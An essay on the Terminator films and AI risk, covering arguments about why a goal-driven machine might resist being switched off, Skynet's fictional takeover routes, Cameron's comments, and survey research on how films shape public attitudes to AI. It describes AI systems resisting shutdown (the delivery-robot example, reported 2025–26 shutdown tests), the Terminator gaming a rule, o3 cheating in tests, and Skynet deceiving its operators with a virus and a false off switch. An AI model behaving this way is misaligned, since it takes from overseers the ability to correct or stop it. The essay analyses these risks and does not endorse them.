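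A delivery robot has one parcel left. If it keeps running, it has a 95 per cent chance of delivering the parcel. If someone switches it off, there is a 30 per cent chance that a member of staff will notice the parcel and deliver it. The robot could lock the door to keep people away from its switch, but this would take time and reduce its chance to 90 per cent. If its only goal is for the parcel to be delivered, it should lock the door, because 90 is more than 30.

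Now suppose that a second robot is waiting and would deliver the parcel with a probability of 94 per cent. Locking the door would lower the chance from 94 to 90 per cent, so the first robot should let people switch it off. The conclusion therefore depends on several premises:

- The system chooses its actions by predicting their effect on a goal.
- The goal concerns something that happens after the shutdown, and the system expects to do better at it than whoever would take over.
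- The system knows that people can switch it off, and has some way to prevent this that does not cost more than it gains.
- Nothing in the goal counts against resisting, such as a strong preference for letting people correct it.

A serious objection is that today's systems may not pursue goals this consistently. A language model might try hard to finish a task in one conversation but, in another, drop it as soon as the user changes the subject. The argument is much less useful for predicting what such a system would do.

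There is also a dispute about whether almost any goal would give a machine a reason to stay on. If switching it off leads to one outcome and leaving it on keeps three others possible, a goal that ranks the four at random has a three in four chance of favouring an outcome that requires staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the chance is 99 in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for environments with certain symmetries. But engineers don't pick goals at random. They train systems on particular tasks and can reward them for stopping when asked, so a count of possible goals is weak evidence about the goals that real systems will have.

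Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, and researchers have proposed ways to do so. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, considers a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it instead lets a person who knows which case is true decide, the plan goes ahead only if it is good. That is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so the machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

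The result depends on how much the machine trusts the person's judgement. If it expects the person to decide by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5, and it does better to go ahead. A machine that is certain about what people want also gains nothing by waiting. Skynet's operators reach for the switch in a panic, so a machine might discount their judgement.

In shutdown tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with attempts to switch them off, occasionally even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Other models complied. Critics attribute the interference to ambiguous instructions, to training that rewards finishing a task, or to models acting out the kind of scene the test resembles. They do not see it as evidence of a wish to survive.

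### How well Skynet fits the argument

The 1991 Skynet resists a shutdown, understands what the shutdown would do, and has the means to prevent it. In these respects it resembles Omohundro's chess machine, except that it has an arsenal. But if people told Skynet to defend the United States, it could not serve that goal by getting Russia to destroy the country. A machine with that goal might lock the control room doors if it expected a shutdown to leave the country undefended, but it would not invite a nuclear attack on the people it was protecting.

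Nobody in either film states Skynet's goal, so viewers can make sense of the attack in two ways. Skynet's instructions may have left out protecting the population, for example by telling it to defeat every threat to the defence network. The attack would then follow from a misspecified goal, and The Conversation discusses the plot under the heading "Wrong performance goals". Alternatively, Skynet may have come to value survival for its own sake. In that case Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun are right to ask where a machine would get such a drive, because the film's only explanation is that Skynet woke up.

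In the films, "self-aware" may mean that Skynet has feelings, or only that it knows it is a machine with an off switch. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument requires only that knowledge, not an awakening. The films don't distinguish between the two meanings, and they give a time of day at which Skynet becomes self-aware. This encourages the idea that a machine is safe until it becomes conscious.

The films also make Skynet hostile, which does not follow from wanting to stay on. The Terminator calls the Americans Skynet's "enemies", and the opening caption of the 1984 film describes a war to exterminate mankind. A system that only wanted to stay on could have tried to reassure its operators, copied itself elsewhere or pretended to be harmless until they stopped worrying. All of these would have been much less risky than a nuclear war. Extermination requires the further belief that people will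 remain a danger as long as any are alive.

Reese says that after the war, patrol machines from automated factories round up the survivors and take them to camps for "orderly disposal", where some prisoners are kept alive to load the bodies. Shmoop finds it odd that Skynet did not build machines for that job, but Skynet may have been short of machines because the war had just destroyed most of the world's industry. Colossus also kept people alive because it needed workers, though Skynet spares only a few, and only for a while.

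Even so, once the missiles have fallen, nobody is left in a control room to switch Skynet off, and hunting down starving survivors as a precaution uses a lot of resources. The hunt, meant to protect Skynet from people, also turns the survivors into the only army able to defeat it. By 2029 this resistance has destroyed Skynet's defences.

The humanoid robots in the story are infiltrators. Their flesh lets them enter the survivors' shelters, where dogs are the best way to detect them. But they are more important to the film than to the war it depicts. In Gulf News' *James Cameron at Megacampus Dubai*, the director recalls that *The Terminator* came from a dream of a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. The robot came first, and the defence computer explains its origin, which may be why there is so little about Skynet in the film.

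Skynet uses time travel as a last resort. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* recounts a police interview in which a psychologist asks Reese why the computer didn't just kill John Connor in his own time. Reese replies that it had no alternative, since it had already lost the war. Time travel lets Skynet attack a waitress in Los Angeles instead of an army, which sets up the film's chase, but the argument about shutdown doesn't depend on it.

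### Skynet as a virus, a consumer product and Legion

Later films keep the nuclear war and replace the machine, usually with whatever technology people were worrying about when the film came out:

| Film | What people think they are getting | How the machine gets power |
|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) | Skynet, military software that makes fast decisions and stops cyberattacks | It spreads over the internet as a virus, and officers then connect it to the defence network |
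| *Terminator Genisys* (2015) | Genisys, an operating system that links all their devices | Consumers order it in advance, and the armed forces adopt it too |
| *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) | Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare | It turns on the people who built it for war |

The 2003 film has the cleverest takeover in the series. A virus that nobody can identify is spreading through civilian and military networks. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses Robert Brewster, the Air Force general in charge of Skynet, to use it against the virus. Brewster is reluctant because Skynet would need control of every military system to do this. The chairman asks whether Brewster would still control Skynet and, when Brewster says yes, tells him to go ahead.

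The virus is Skynet, which has been copying itself across the internet. The officers have unknowingly ordered Skynet to delete itself and given it control of the armed forces to do so. Skynet uses that control to turn the laboratory's robots on the staff, and later launches the missiles.

A genie that followed orders literally would have obeyed this one and vanished. Skynet has the same reason to disobey as in the 1991 film, because carrying out the order would shut it down, but this time nobody panics and nobody knows that the order amounts to a shutdown. The officers mistakenly rely on the system they should be investigating. Liming Zhu's proposal to have one AI inspect another's plans would fail in the same way if the two AIs turned out to be copies of one program.

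John Connor and Brewster's daughter, Kate, then set out to blow up Skynet's central computer. Reaching the hardware had worked against HAL and would work against VIKI a year later. But when Kate and John reach a mountain bunker, they find only old equipment and a shelter. Skynet runs on thousands of ordinary computers around the world, so there is no central computer to destroy.

*Terminator Salvation* (2009), set after the war, adds a false off switch. Skynet leaks a radio signal that appears to shut down its machines. The resistance's commanders test the signal on a machine, which stops, and they plan an attack around it without considering that Skynet might want them to trust it. When they broadcast the signal, Skynet's machines follow it to the commanders' submarine, which they destroy.

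In *Dark Fate*, Sarah's success in the 1991 film has erased Skynet, but other people build Legion, an AI that starts a similar war. The plot could be read as a claim that stopping one project in an arms race only leaves room for a rival, but it is weak evidence for that claim because the studio needed another war to make another Terminator film.

### The Terminator that obeys

The reprogrammed Terminator in *Terminator 2* is the series' example of an obedient machine. It is the same model as the killer in the 1984 film, and its body and intelligence are no safer. It protects John because his older self changed its instructions. Curtin mentions a reading in *Apocalypse Delayed* in which this robot and the newer T-1000 that hunts John show that machines are as capable of good as of harm. The two robots also show that a machine may be only as good as the last person to program it.

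John discovers that the Terminator has to do what he tells it, and tests this by making it stand on one leg. When it is about to shoot a man who has come to help him, he forbids it to kill anyone. So at the hospital where Sarah is a prisoner, it shoots a guard in the legs and reports that he will live. This is mild specification gaming, since the robot follows the rule exactly but John would surely have preferred the guard unwounded.

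The visit to the hospital is John's idea. The Terminator warns him that the T-1000 will probably go there too, but takes him when he orders it to. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" would have refused, because they put protecting people before obeying them. The film presents the Terminator's obedience as a virtue, even though it puts both of them in danger. Obeying John works out well because his order is a decent one, but the robot would have obeyed a crueller child too.

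A longer version of the film includes a scene about control that the cinema version leaves out. The Terminator explains that when Skynet sends its robots out alone, it sets their chips to prevent them from learning, evidently because it doesn't want them to think for themselves. To change the setting, Sarah and John have to remove the chip, which shuts the robot down, and the Terminator calmly tells them how. While the robot is off, Sarah raises a hammer to smash the chip, and John has to talk her out of it.

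In this film, an engineer changes his mind and prevents the war. Miles Dyson has been developing a new processor from the wreckage of the first Terminator, without fully understanding it. In a line that Filmsite quotes, the Terminator holds him "directly responsible" for Skynet. When Dyson learns what his work will lead to, he helps to destroy it and dies in the attempt.

Someone could still use the reprogrammed Terminator's chip to restart the work. The Terminator cannot destroy itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into a vat of molten steel. John orders it to stay, and for once it disobeys him. This scene fits Omohundro's argument better than Skynet does. A machine that values its survival only as a means should accept destruction when that serves its goal better, as the delivery robot did when a good replacement was waiting. But the obedient machine ends by overruling a person for his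 own good, as Colossus did. The audience forgives it because it is right about the chip and gives up power instead of taking it.

### James Cameron on AI since 2023

James Cameron directed and co-wrote the first two films. When asked in July 2023 about warnings from leading AI researchers, he said he shared their concern and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," according to CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* treats that line as a joke, which seems right. Kellman and Bahr also think it unlikely that he meant the original film as a warning.

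He went on more seriously to say that companies developing AI for profit are "teaching greed" and that those developing it for defence are "teaching paranoia", which is close to Reese's description of a computer that sees everyone as a threat. He called the weaponisation of AI the biggest danger. He expected an arms race in which each side builds such weapons because it is sure the other will, and imagined computers fighting a battle too fast for people to de-escalate. Norbert Wiener had the same worry about speed in 1960.

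On 23 October 2024, Cameron sent a video message to a Washington summit on AI and robotics. Wolters (2024) reports in *James Cameron* that the hosts wanted a national strategy for American leadership in robots that use AI. In a video from that year, he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing", according to Kellman and Bahr.

Cameron was more specific in an August 2025 *Rolling Stone* interview, while promoting a book about Hiroshima that he plans to film. The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse* quotes him as seeing a danger of such an apocalypse "where you put AI together with weapons systems", including nuclear ones. He reasoned that leaders may have so little time to decide that only a superintelligence could process the information, though they might be wise enough to keep a person involved. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence"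 is one of three "existential threats"* reports that he counts superintelligence among three threats to humanity's existence. Digital Watch's *James Cameron warns AI could spark a real-life Terminator apocalypse* reports that he also suggested it might help with the other two, and that he was writing a new Terminator film.

In these interviews, Cameron worries about people giving computers control of weapons because they are afraid of being too slow, which is how Skynet gets its power in the 1991 film. He says little about machines becoming self-aware. He is a film-maker, not an AI researcher, so his opinion adds little to the evidence about whether people will hand over that control. It is relevant to the dispute over comparing AI with *The Terminator*, though, because the film's own director has in mind its military plot more than its robots.

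He is less gloomy about AI in filmmaking. In 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image-generating software, and The A.V. Club reports that he has been learning to use such tools for future films. But in CBS News' *Avatar* interview, he called software that creates a character and a performance without an actor "horrifying".

In *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, Roberts (2026) thinks that Hollywood and Cameron himself should pay attention to *Terminator 2*. In the scene, Sarah tells Dyson that men like him built the hydrogen bomb and know nothing about creating a life. The comparison is harsh for Cameron, who is trying out image software that nobody has proposed putting in control of missiles. But Dyson thought he was designing a better processor, not a weapon that would kill three billion people.

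## What surveys and experiments show about films and attitudes to AI

Surveys and a few experiments suggest that films such as *The Terminator* have much less influence on public fear of AI than many people assume. Reminding people of Skynet hardly changes their opinion of AI, and people who watch a lot of science fiction are, if anything, keener on developing it. But these studies are better at ruling out a large, immediate effect than at measuring how decades of robot films have affected a whole population.

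### How a story might change a belief

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. No computer has ever taken over the world, so anyone who tries to imagine it will probably think of a film.

Repetition may affect attitudes more than any single film. According to cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed in his research on television, heavy viewers gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. Someone who has watched many films in which computers turn on their makers may start to expect real computers to do the same.

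The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences". In a passage reprinted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy novels shaped American foreign policy* (2018), they say they think people build a mental picture from a story, and that this picture affects how they understand the world and behave in politics. They reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts. If Daniel and Musgrave are right, people can rely on fictional evidence without noticing.

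Films may also supply *frames*, storylines that suggest what an issue is about. Researchers often find two frames in news about AI. The "social progress" frame presents AI as a way to solve problems and improve lives, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as a technology that may get out of control. A viewer might pick up the "Pandora's box" frame from *The Terminator* and later use it to make sense of a news story.

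People who frame AI weapons through the same film can still take opposite sides. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States would do "if our competitors go to Terminators". Work used the film to illustrate the danger of falling behind in an arms race. Campaigners use the same robot to argue that nobody should build such weapons.

*Popular culture and genetics* describes research in which people drew on fiction selectively and critically, knowing it was fiction. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a member of a focus group on AI in medicine who probably first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and said they represented "a fantasy world". Someone who learns from *The Terminator* that AI is a fantasy may worry less about real AI.

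These theories lead to different predictions. If vivid examples are enough, showing people a picture of a Terminator should immediately make them more fearful. Cultivation theory predicts a difference between heavy viewers and everyone else. If films mainly supply frames, their effect should depend on what people read and hear about AI afterwards.

### The killer-robot experiment

"Killer robot" is a popular name for an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty to ban such weapons. The name can remind people of *The Terminator*, and news outlets often illustrate the subject with pictures from the films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaign of scaring people with science fiction.

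For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Charli Carpenter interviewed the campaign's leaders and attended its events. She had also tested the accusation in a survey, which found that Americans' support for a ban campaign did not change when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people are frightened by the weapons themselves rather than the label. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to the weapons was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. Soldiers are unlikely to have learned about weapons mainly from films.

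Carpenter and Kevin Young followed this with a larger experiment, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. They also gave each person a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when asked about weapons.

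Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half, chance can produce a difference of up to about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect, but probably not one large enough to explain why most Americans dislike these weapons.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and this link was stronger when they answered the questions about films first. Only the keenest fans showed this pattern. The researchers chose who answered the film questions first, so they can attribute the extra opposition among fans to that reminder. But they didn't control who had seen the films, so fans may have differed from other people before seeing them. The result is also more likely to be a fluke because it appeared in only one part of the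 sample.

Young and Carpenter point out that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their opposition in their own words. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. This is only weak evidence against the films' influence, because people often do not know where their fears come from. Someone whose unease began with *The Terminator* could sincerely say they object because a machine should not decide who dies.

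### Skynet as a picture and as a first thought

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing *The Terminator* itself. In March 2020 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read the same definition of AI, but the researchers randomly chose which sentences and pictures each person saw with it.

Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both sentences and some read neither. One group saw pictures of Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, a second saw two friendly-looking real robots, a third saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, and a fourth saw no pictures. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers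 into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. Each picture group had about 500 people, so a change of two tenths of a point would probably have shown up. The sentences had a small effect. People who read only the hopeful one scored 2.59 on average and people who read only the frightening one scored 2.41, but neither score differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read neither.

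The combination of words and pictures also had a small effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. This gap cannot measure the effect of Skynet, because the two groups also read opposite sentences. The result fits the theory that films supply frames, since the menacing pictures seem to have had an effect only when paired with a sentence that told people how to interpret them.

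A logo and a still photograph are a much weaker stimulus than a two-hour film. Most participants had probably also heard of the Terminator long before March 2020, so the experiment could only measure the effect of reminding them of it.

In the same survey the researchers asked people what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the answers:

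| What people mentioned | Number out of 1,936 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology in general, such as robots or computers | 935 | 48% |
| Any danger that fits the Pandora's box frame | 260 | 13% |
| A takeover or the end of the world | 56 | 3% |
| Any science fiction | 203 | 11% |
| The Terminator or Skynet | 35 | 2% |
| HAL or *2001* | 10 | 0.5% |
| Any benefit that fits the social progress frame | 172 | 9% |

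The Terminator was the most common fictional answer, but only 2 per cent of people gave it. Respondents were asked only for their first thought, and many answered with a single word, so others may have thought of Skynet a second later. People who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than comparable people who did not. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely to mention danger, whereas those who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits.

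The researchers interviewed 1,205 of these people again that autumn. Those who followed technology news had become somewhat more supportive of AI. Brewer and colleagues think this is because the news was mostly favourable. Of the 114 stories they examined from the period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a Pandora's box. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change.

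Watching science fiction did predict a difference in support when combined with other habits, and the direction depended on the habit. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a support score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched it. But among the fans, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. Perhaps people talk more about frightening films than reassuring ones. These gaps compare people at the extremes, and adding the combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in answers. They are still a reason to doubt that science fiction pushes everyone in the same direction.

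### Why science fiction fans like AI

In August 2020 the University of Delaware reported that 67 per cent of the people in this survey who frequently watched science fiction wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not watch it. The frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that Hollywood turns people against AI.

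For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were (a correlation of −0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes). In separate analyses of each film, seeing *WALL-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man* was weakly linked to warmer attitudes, while seeing *The Terminator* had no significant link to attitudes.

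The pattern extends to technologies that do not exist. In a survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers, even after researchers accounted for age, education, politics and other differences. The television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds kept as slaves and tortured with electricity, but such episodes evidently do not turn every viewer against the idea.

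The obvious explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch films about it. Riek and colleagues raise this possibility, and their sample makes it hard to dismiss. They recruited 132 of their 287 participants at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where the audience came in costume and actors performed scenes from the film.

This kind of choice can hide a negative effect on support for AI. Suppose half of 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts, and that without science fiction, 80 per cent of the enthusiasts and 40 per cent of the others would support AI. If 350 enthusiasts and 150 of the others watch science fiction, and it lowers support by 5 percentage points in each group, then 75 per cent of the 350 and 35 per cent of the 150 support AI. That is 315 of the 500 viewers, or 63 per cent. Among the 500 people who don't watch, 80 per cent of the 150 enthusiasts and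 40 per cent of the 350 others support AI, which is 260 people, or 52 per cent. Support is 11 points higher among viewers, a difference nearly as large as the gap in the Delaware survey, even though watching lowered support in both groups.

Brewer and colleagues partly tested this by comparing people who were alike in sex, education, income, party, deference to scientists, reliance on technology and several other respects. The link between science fiction and support for AI then became too small to distinguish from chance, as one would expect if the fans' other characteristics explained their enthusiasm. But they also adjusted for how closely people followed technology news, which would have removed part of a real effect if films lead some viewers to follow that news.

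Another possibility is that films raise hope and fear together. A viewer may leave the cinema both more excited about what AI could do and more worried about losing control of it. She might still give the same answer as before if asked only whether she supports developing AI, so a survey would show no effect.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asking about hopes and fears separately. Among respondents who took a side, 83 per cent of those who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically were optimistic about its future, compared with 64 per cent of those who thought the depictions unrealistic. The first group was also more likely to say that AI could take over the world, which seems to be what the theory predicts.

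The evidence for the difference in fear is weak, however, and the difference in optimism is better established. Of the 455 people who found the depictions realistic, 108 (24 per cent) thought AI could take over, compared with 33 (19 per cent) of the 175 who found them unrealistic. In a standard test on these figures, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five. The paper reports a much stronger result, possibly because its test also included the many people who had no opinion about realism.

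Nader and colleagues also found that people who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. Thirty-five per cent of respondents called the portrayal of AI in the Terminator series realistic, and 49 per cent called it unrealistic. A larger share, 54 per cent, called the portrayal realistic in *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

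The Delaware figures don't necessarily contradict the killer-robot experiment, where fans were more hostile than other people, because the experiment was about weapons and the Delaware survey was about AI in general. Someone who loves science fiction can look forward to a robot that cleans the kitchen and still oppose arming robots.

### Which studies can show cause

If researchers decide at random who sees a film, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in attitudes is probably an effect of the film. The difference may have existed already if people chose for themselves whether to see it.

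| Study | What the researchers assigned | What people had chosen for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | The name of the weapons and the order of the questions | The films they had seen |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Sentences and pictures about AI | |
| Riek and colleagues | Nothing | The films they had seen |
| Nader and colleagues | Nothing | Their sources of information and views on realism |
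| Brewer and colleagues | Nothing, but they interviewed people twice | Their viewing, news and conversations |

Unlike these experiments, one by Markus Appel and his co-authors used a whole film. Some participants watched a film with a humanlike robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanlike robots afterwards, which was related to a stronger link in their minds between such robots and themselves. The experiment suggests that a film can make a strange technology feel familiar, which is another reason why viewers might warm to it. A film about extermination might not have the same effect.

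Fiction can also make people more hostile, though the best evidence for this isn't about AI. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris report three experiments on stories about oppressive future societies. According to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*, these stories increased support for radical and violent political action. The results concern how people should respond to an unjust government, not whether computers are dangerous.

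No study here isolates the effect of *WarGames* or *The Terminator*. A direct test would take people who had never seen *The Terminator*, show it to half of them and a different action film to the rest, then ask everyone about AI some weeks later. Such people would be hard to find, and even American adults who have never seen the film have come across its red eyes and catchphrases in advertisements, jokes and newspaper headlines. A well-run experiment would therefore measure only the extra effect of watching it. If the film has changed how almost everyone imagines AI, it has changed the comparison group too, and a survey taken today cannot show what people would think if James Cameron had never made it.

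*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. Its search used phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes", which would tend to find papers that already assumed harm. It also excluded conference papers, such as the one by Riek and colleagues, which found viewers more favourable. The review's conclusion is much stronger than the experiments with Skynet's picture and the killer-robot label can support.

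Asking viewers whether films influenced them is not a reliable way to find out. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) found that 113 of 121 volunteers thought science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, though only 16 said it had done so extremely. The researchers recruited people through science fiction and AI forums and their own contacts, and about a third of the sample had doctorates. People can also wrongly believe that a film influenced them, or be influenced without knowing it.

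### British fears and American polls

Most of this research is American, but some covers Britain. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* examines how fiction and non-fiction portray AI in the English-speaking West, particularly in Britain. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described eight common ideas about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful, to a representative sample of 1,078 British people and asked how each made them feel. Only the ideas that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots.

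Those answers show that takeover plots worry British people when someone describes them. People need not have learned this worry from films, because the idea of machines overpowering humanity is unpleasant enough to frighten someone who has never heard of Skynet.

How many people say they fear an AI takeover depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In the spring of 2020, when Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for their first thought about AI, 3 per cent mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. In Nader and colleagues' survey that same spring, 19 per cent ticked "take over the world" on a list of things AI could do. When YouGov asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, 46 per cent said very or somewhat concerned. Part of the difference is probably a real increase in fear since 2020. But it is also easier to agree with a fear that a pollster suggests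 than to think of it unprompted, so these three figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then jumped to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023 and was still 50 per cent in 2025. The question doesn't mention a takeover, so the answers also reflect worries about jobs, privacy and cheating at school.

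*The Terminator* had been available for nearly forty years, so it cannot explain the timing of that jump by itself, but other things had changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried a capable AI system for the first time. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered both at length.

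A new film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, also opened about three weeks before Pew's 2023 survey. It earned roughly $172 million in American and Canadian cinemas over its whole run, or about 16 million tickets at $11 each. A rise of 14 percentage points among American adults is about 36 million people. Even if everyone who bought a ticket had seen the film before the survey and changed their mind because of it, most of the rise would need another explanation.

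Old films may still have contributed to the rise, since a warning about superintelligence may be more frightening to someone who can already picture Skynet. In that case the film and the warning would produce the fear together, and there would be no clear way to divide it between them. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues is slight evidence for this, because support for AI was lowest when the picture of Skynet came with a sentence about the end of humanity. But people in 2023 also had much better reasons to worry than the experiment gave its participants, since some of the scientists who had built AI systems were telling them to worry.

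## Whether AI risk should be compared with The Terminator

Scientists who warn about AI are often asked whether they mean something like *The Terminator*. Some of their colleagues think the fear rests on the same mistake as the film, which is to assume that a machine would want power as a warlord does. Many people who fear AI also reject the comparison, because they think it misrepresents a serious problem and makes it sound silly. A few writers reply that the film gets the main point right and that denying this only confuses people.

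### Do the films give machines human drives?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors win status and reproduce. Machines, in their view, never acquired a survival instinct because they did not evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance.

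Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and even imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, though under human command. They think that worrying about an AI takeover distracts people from these weapons, job losses and failures in systems that lives depend on.

Pinker makes the same point about motives in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) and adds that a computer could not seize power alone. It would need people to build its processors and connect it to the world, and without their help it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He admits that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off, but advises against building one.

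Nobody in *Terminator 2* means to build a dangerous AI, yet Congress gives Skynet the cooperation it needs. A film can't show that real governments would do the same. But Pinker's argument reassures only someone who expects people to withhold their cooperation, as he does. He points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks because governments and engineers learned from accidents. He sees no reason why they would suddenly hand control to untested machines.

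Pinker calls the fear of a badly worded goal self-refuting. He says it assumes that people would be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough not to test it, and that the AI could rewire brains but not understand what people meant. His point about misunderstanding is weak, because a system can understand an intention without pursuing it, as o3 apparently did when it cheated in METR's tests. His point about testing is stronger, provided that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does afterwards.

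### Piper, skluug and Yglesias

The journalist Kelsey Piper takes AI risk seriously but dislikes the comparison with The Terminator. In a March 2021 podcast, transcribed by the pseudonymous writer skluug, she said that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" have damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of them find the subject ridiculous. She preferred to compare AI with the cigarette company Philip Morris, presumably because the company did great harm in pursuit of profit without hating its customers.

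Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, writes in a summary of AI risk for *The Conversation* that the Terminator is strong and armoured but lacks the one characteristic people need to worry about, extreme intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, likewise says in its list of AI myths that the danger is a competent AI with the wrong goal.

Skluug defended the comparison in a 2022 essay, arguing that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skluug thinks these two possibilities explain both why the films' villain is believable and why researchers are worried. An expert who says "It's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they misunderstood or the expert is hiding something.

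Matthew Yglesias, who had asked Piper about the film on the podcast, agrees with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, 2022). He recommends comparing AI with Skynet but not with the androids. He suggests that AI safety researchers making small talk agree that their work is basically about *The Terminator*, then explain that they mean the defence computer that decides humanity is the threat.

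Piper and skluug therefore disagree more about the film and its audience than about AI. LeCun, however, disagrees with skluug about AI. Skluug thinks a machine could attack people merely because they were in the way of its goal, while LeCun thinks it would need a drive that nobody has given it.

### Hatred, consciousness and robot bodies

Some of this disagreement comes from misremembering the films. Skluug notes that Skynet attacks in self-defence, and suspects that critics who remember it as hateful are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech calling humanity a plague. Skluug also points out an error in a Vox article rejecting the comparison, in which the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that people built Skynet to slaughter other people. A commenter who is evidently Matthews admitted under skluug's essay that he had not seen the film for a while.

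Still, Skynet's hunt for the survivors goes well beyond self-defence, so a viewer who comes away remembering a hostile machine has not simply misunderstood.

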